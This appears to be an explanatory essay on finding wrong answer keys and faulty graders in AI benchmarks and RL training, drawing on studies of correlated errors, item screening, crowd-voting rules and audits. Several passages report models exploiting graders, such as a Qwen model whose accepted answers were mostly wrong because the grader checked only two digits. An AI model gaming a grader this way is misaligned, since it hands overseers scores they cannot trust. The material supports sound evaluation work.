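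Developers can also look for questions where several strong models give the same answer and the answer key marks it wrong. This agreement is weaker evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. The table shows how likely their answer is to be right when all three agree and the key differs.

| | 5% of keys wrong | 30% of keys wrong |
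|---|---|---|
| Models make mistakes independently | 97% | over 99% |
| Models always make the same mistakes | 17% | 57% |

Real models fall between the two rows. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models shared more mistakes. Two models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models with about 82% accuracy would have reached 91% by majority vote if their mistakes had been independent. Voting actually raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

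These studies, though, count an answer as wrong when it differs from the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly will appear to make the same mistake. Some of the measured overlap may therefore come from correct answers marked wrong.

The majority answer can also be wrong when a single model is right. On the Colombian law questions, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes as a sign of the group's collective knowledge. But if each question has four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that is a good reason to check the question, but it isn't enough to overturn the key.

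### Questions that don't fit the rest of the test

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for questions that strong models get wrong and weaker models get right. They started from the usual practice of ranking models by average score. If the average captures everything about a model's ability, the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly must have the form

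$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $z_j$ is the question's difficulty. This is known as the Rasch model. A more able model has a better chance on every question, so models that get one question right should also tend to get the others right. Apart from chance variation, no question should have a negative correlation with another question or with the total score.

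Suppose four models score 90, 80, 60 and 50 on a test, and on one question only the two weakest are marked right. The correlation between that question and the total score is −0.95. A wrong answer key can cause this if the strong models know the right answer and the weaker ones make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

A grading program can also mark a correct answer wrong. One question in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math, asks for the total cost of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The program accepted "\$7" but rejected "\$7.00", even though the question itself gave prices to two decimal places. Truong and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before an earlier revision of the benchmark and the second-highest after it.

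Truong and colleagues calculated three statistics for each question. The first is its correlation with the total score, as in the example. The second is its average tetrachoric correlation with the other questions, which treats each right or wrong answer as the visible result of an underlying continuous ability. The third is a scalability coefficient, which compares how strongly the question is related to the rest of the test with what would be expected by chance. The three statistics flagged somewhat different questions, so using all of them finds more flaws but also produces more false alarms.

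For each of nine benchmarks, reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious questions, as ranked by tetrachoric correlation. On the benchmark with the highest rate of real flaws, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) had them. Choosing questions at random would find far fewer on a typical benchmark. The earlier revision of GSM8K found 88 invalid questions out of 997, so a random 50 would include only four or five.

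Truong and colleagues recommend using the method with 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, because similar models add little information. Public leaderboards can supply the models' results for a well-known benchmark, but a developer would have to run all the models on a private training set.

The correlation check also can't assess a question that every model fails, because the results don't vary, so developers still need the simpler check for tasks that nobody passes. A sound question can have a negative correlation if the test measures two different skills. A flagged question may also be flawed because its grading accepts wrong answers, not because it rejects correct ones. In a safety benchmark, one flagged question used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that took the word literally and wrote about birds got better scores.

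Truong and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions, giving it each question, the answer key and several models' responses. About 30 of the questions were invalid, and in 93.3% of those cases the fault was in the grading program. They report that o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision. With only about 30 to find, a single false alarm would lower precision to about 97%, so the 98% may be the share of all 100 questions that o1 classified correctly. Either result is very good, but the questions were easy for o1, and it would probably do worse at reviewing problems it couldn't solve.

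### When a minority knows better

A majority vote misses a correct answer that only a few people know. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a rule that can recover it. Each person answers the question and also predicts how other people will answer. The rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

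The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. *The First Derivative of the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019) reports that 33% of people answered no, while the average prediction was that 23% would. The rule correctly picks "no" because more people chose it than predicted. People who know about Harrisburg expect to be outvoted, while people who say yes expect almost everyone to agree with them.

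Asking people how confident they are wouldn't be enough. Prelec and colleagues prove this with idealized versions of two questions, the Philadelphia question and one asking whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
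| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence are identical, so no method that uses only them can get both questions right. The predictions differ because people have different expectations about each city. In the Philadelphia example, 95% of people would say yes if it were the capital, and 67% say yes when it isn't. People don't know which is true, so their predictions fall between the two figures. The actual vote is 67%, the bottom of that range, which shows that Philadelphia isn't the capital.

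The rule assumes that an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false, and that people know roughly how the vote would go in either case. If nobody in the group has real evidence for a surprising correct answer, their predictions can't reveal that it is right.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. A majority vote can lose knowledge that individuals have, as it did with art prices. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that a \$100,000 work was worth more than \$30,000, but a majority of the panel recognized this only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work high-priced from 50% to about 25%.

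To apply the rule, people who grade model outputs would also predict what share of raters will accept each answer. If 20% of raters accept an unusual answer and the average prediction was 10%, the answer would count as correct under the rule, although a majority vote would reject it.

#### Tests on language models

The surprisingly popular rule has done worse than majority vote with language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models with accuracies from 60% to 90%. With two answer options, majority vote was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%. They also prove that, if the models err independently and do no worse than guessing, majority vote gives the correct answer a larger average lead than the rule does.

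But this rule differs somewhat from the one that worked for people, because Ai and colleagues didn't ask the models to predict each other's answers. They shuffled the answer labels, then calculated how often each model's answer occurred alongside another's across the whole set of questions. So when a model has learned an obscure fact, the method can't capture whether it would predict being outvoted on that particular question.

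Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, did ask for predictions. They took 25 answers from each of five open models on four sets of yes-or-no questions and tried five ways of combining them, including the surprisingly popular rule. None consistently improved on a single answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The makers of that exam screened out questions that leading models could answer, which probably explains why the models' shared signals favored wrong answers. On the other sets, the reversed rule did no better than chance.

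Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that groups of language models rarely include an informed minority that also expects the majority to be wrong. They found that models agreed more often than chance even when asked to choose A, B, C or D after a string of random characters, where no answer was correct. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested the rule on 871 code-review items and found it about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote of four models, but better calibrated. For now, the rule looks more useful with human experts than with judge models.

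### Investigating a single answer

After screening flags a question, a reviewer has to determine whether the rejected answer is right. A reviewer who sees the answer key first may look for reasons to agree with it, as annotators tend to do with machine-made labels. Answering the question first, or writing down what a correct answer must satisfy, is safer. The reviewer can then compare the key and the model's answer without knowing which is which.

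OpenAI's engineers partly did this on SWE-Bench Pro. They judged each flagged task before reading the automated analysis, but they could see the reference solution from the start. Their total still differed from the agent review's by 49, so the two must have disagreed about at least 49 of the 286 flagged tasks, or 17%. A single reviewer's verdict on a disputed task can easily be wrong.

Solving the problem again helps only if the second attempt can go wrong in a different way. Asking the same model again rarely meets this condition. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured repeated judgments by the same model and found a median correlation of 1.00. Taking the majority of three such judgments reduced the average loss by only 0.001. Using a different method gives better evidence. For example, if the model calculated a probability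 with algebra, a developer can estimate it by simulation.

If the answer is a program, a reviewer can run it and change one thing at a time. In the Pylint task, where a hidden test required a function called `get_annotation`, the reviewer could rename the model's function to match and run the tests again. If they pass, the code was correct and had failed only because of the function's name.

Many answers also have consequences that are easier to check than the answer itself. In the SymPy task, the disputed solution was $x=0$ for the equation $x^n = a \bmod p$, where $p$ divides $a$. Substituting zero makes both sides zero modulo $p$, so the solution is valid. This doesn't show that the list of solutions is complete, so a reviewer needs to know what a check has confirmed.

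#### What a proof checker can't confirm

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. Unless the checker has a bug, a proof that passes establishes the formal statement. But the checker can't confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

An unexpectedly short proof is a good reason to reread the statement. For example, it is a known theorem that for every positive whole number $n$ there is a prime greater than $n$ and at most $2n$. If someone formalizes this in Lean for every natural number, the statement also covers zero, because Lean's natural numbers start there. No prime is both greater than 0 and at most 0, so a model could correctly disprove the formal statement in a line or two without refuting the theorem.

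Epoch AI takes this risk seriously in its benchmark of 68 unsolved problems. Fifty of the formal statements came from an existing Google project, and AI wrote the other 18. Epoch AI has done an initial review of those 18, which they passed, but it warns they may contain errors and is seeking more expert review.

Formal checking can also reject good work. A correct proof in ordinary language gets no credit on this benchmark until the model has translated it into Lean, which can be a huge job. One AI-generated proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a result that nobody had formalized. A model that runs out of budget during the translation gets the same score as one that couldn't solve the problem at all.

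### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Sometimes a reviewer can confirm that an answer works but can't see any general idea behind it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such ideas can be taught. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human.

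Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a direction in the network's internal activity, a vector $v$, such that

$$v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

at each step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ is the activity for the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ the activity for a worse one. The method favors vectors with few non-zero entries, so that each one captures a single concept. It can also reverse the inequality to find things that AlphaZero avoids.

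Many of the resulting vectors described nothing useful. To filter them, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the later version in positions involving each vector's concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with that of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because human games could explain them as well as AlphaZero's games could.

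Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

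In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The moved pawn leaves Black's king vulnerable and makes a later queen sacrifice work, although the detour looks like a waste of time. Schut and colleagues note that White would have a losing position if the pawn had stayed where it was, so people can check the reason for the strange move.

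The scores are weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned each concept. Only four grandmasters took part, and no comparison group studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general. A solution also counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. A student can learn to predict a teacher's consistent mistakes, so successful teaching shows that there is a pattern to learn, but not that the pattern is right. In chess, AlphaZero's results against strong opponents show that it is right. A new idea in medicine or law would need an independent test.

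### Deciding what to train on

The developer may still be unsure after investigating. Let $q$ be the estimated chance that the answer is right, $L$ the loss from training away a correct behavior, and $F$ the loss from reinforcing a fault. Penalizing the answer has an expected loss of $qL$, and rewarding it has an expected loss of $(1-q)F$. The developer can also leave the answer out of training until someone settles the question, with a loss of $H$ from the review work and the missed training. The table uses invented values of $L=10$, $F=30$ and $H=3$.

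| Chance that the answer is right | Cost of penalizing | Cost of rewarding | Cost of waiting | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 28.5 | 3 | Penalize |
| 50% | 5 | 15 | 3 | Wait |
| 95% | 9.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Reward |

With these values, waiting has the lowest expected loss when the chance that the behavior is correct is between 30% and 90%. If the possible fault were deleting a customer's data, $F$ might be 1,000, and the developer should wait even at 95%.

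Reinforcing a fault can do a lot of harm if the model can exploit it widely, as happened when a grader rewarded any answer containing the word "python". But training away a rare correct behavior is also harmful, because the model may stop producing it and nobody will get another chance to notice the mistake. If a rare behavior would do little harm even if it were a fault, that risk is a reason to wait before training it away.

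GRPO discourages a disputed answer that gets a reward of zero, so a zero doesn't hold the answer out of training. The earlier group had three correct answers by the usual method, one by an unusual method and four wrong answers. If the developer removes the unusual answer before calculating the average, the usual answers each get an advantage of +1.15, the wrong answers each get −0.87, and the unusual answer gets no direct update. But the usual method would still gain probability, and some of that could come from the unusual method, so it is safer to hold out the whole question.

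Disputed questions are probably harder than average, so a long review backlog would leave the model training mostly on easy ones. The developer should also save the disputed answer, since the model may not produce it again for a long time. If a reviewer later finds it correct, the developer can fix the grader and use the answer for fine-tuning.

### Why the training record isn't enough

A developer can hold out an answer only if somebody has questioned it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a developer can't tell from the record of a training run alone whether the grader is accepting wrong answers, even if the record includes every prompt, answer, grade and update.

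Suppose two training runs have the same starting model, grader and random choices, but all the accepted answers are correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. The model writes the same first answer in both runs, gets the same grade and is updated in the same way, so every later answer is the same too. An automatic monitor that uses only the record must therefore give the same verdict on both runs and be wrong about one of them.

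For the same reason, a monitor can't reliably identify which accepted answers are wrong. No correction that uses only the record is guaranteed to make wrong answers less common without also losing correct ones. Collecting more grades from the same grader doesn't help.

The main analysis assumes that the grader never rejects a correct answer. Moya and colleagues point out that the impossibility results hold without this assumption, because allowing false rejections only adds to the possibilities consistent with the record. Their argument also applies to detecting false rejections, since two runs could have identical records and differ only in whether a rejected answer was correct.

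The result applies only to monitors that have no other information about the task. The screening methods avoid it by using other models' results and an assumption about how ability affects scores. A reviewer who runs the code or checks a consequence of the answer also adds new information.

#### What audits add

Moya and colleagues add that information through audits, which show whether an accepted answer is correct. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the model gives a correct answer and $p_H$ the probability that it gives a wrong answer that the grader accepts. If the grader accepts every correct answer, the acceptance rate is $p = p_G + p_H$.

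The correction pushes the model away from wrong answers that the audits found, but omits any part of the push that would change how fast $p$ grows. If $p_H$ falls relative to its previous course while $p$ grows as before, $p_G$ must rise relative to its own previous course by the same amount.

The test used a small Qwen model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right but earlier ones were wrong. After ordinary GRPO training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing about a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

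This is an impressive result for partial auditing, but the task had one obvious shortcut and the audits were always right. Ordinary training may involve many different faults, and auditing a quarter of the answers might not turn up enough examples of each.

The guarantee also doesn't fully extend to graders that reject correct answers. In that case,

$$p_G = p - p_H + p_R$$

where $p_R$ is the probability of a correct answer that the grader rejects. The correction could make accepted mistakes less common while $p_R$ fell even faster than accepted correct answers increased, so the model would become less accurate overall. Moya and colleagues would need a limit on how fast $p_R$ can fall to rule this out. Their audits also cover only accepted answers, so they would never find a false rejection.

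A developer can estimate how often wrong answers are accepted and correct ones rejected by auditing random samples of both accepted and rejected answers. If 100 randomly chosen rejections include no correct answers, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all rejections are mistaken. Screening can't provide this estimate because it deliberately picks unusual cases.

### Reviewing only the rejections

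People are much more likely to appeal a failing grade than a passing one. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. The grader rejects 70 of the right answers and accepts 60 of the wrong ones.

| Review | Answers counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 690 | 69% |
| Rejected answers only | 760 | 76% |
| Rejected and accepted answers | 700 | 70% |

Before any review, the number of correct answers marked wrong nearly equals the number of wrong answers marked correct, so the score is close to accurate. Reviewing only the rejected answers fixes 70 grading mistakes but leaves the score six points too high, because the wrong answers marked correct still count. The problem is worse if a developer reviews its own model's failures and compares the result with other models' unreviewed scores.

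The same review is more useful in training. It lowers the false-rejection rate from 10% to zero and leaves the false-acceptance rate at 20%, so correct answers have a clearer advantage over wrong ones. But the 60 wrong answers still earn full reward, and the model may learn to produce more of them.

Reviewers who see only possible false rejections may also come to expect that the model is right. Mixing in accepted answers and some answers known to be wrong would make this less likely and let the developer measure the reviewers' error rate.

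### One disputed answer from start to finish

The table-of-contents task from SWE-Bench Pro shows how these steps fit together. Its instructions call for one leading space, but its hidden tests require two. Suppose a model's function writes one space and fails the tests.

The developer first checks how other models did on the task. If most strong models fail and their outputs begin with one space, the task deserves a closer look, though the models could all be making the same mistake. It is also a warning sign if usually weak models pass more often than strong ones.

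An engineer who hasn't seen the tests or the model's code then reads the instructions and writes down the expected output for an entry called "Chapter 1". The examples give one space. A second engineer checks whether other code in the project relies on two. If it does, the case is less clear, because a careful programmer might have noticed the conflict.

Next, the developer runs the model's function and adds one space to the start of its output. If the tests now pass, the spacing was the only reason for the failure. The developer can also check whether the project's existing code reads the model's original one-space output as the same entry. A formal proof wouldn't help, because someone would first have to decide whether the formal statement should require one space or two.

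Suppose the project reads both versions correctly and the engineers are nearly certain the model followed the instructions. An extra space does almost no harm, but penalizing the model for following explicit instructions could affect its work on other tasks. The developer should therefore keep the task out of training until someone corrects the tests to require one space.

The developer then regrades every saved attempt, including those that passed the old tests. In those, the model wrote two spaces, contrary to the examples, so they will now fail. The model's reasoning may show whether it found a good reason for two spaces in the project's code or remembered the original solution.
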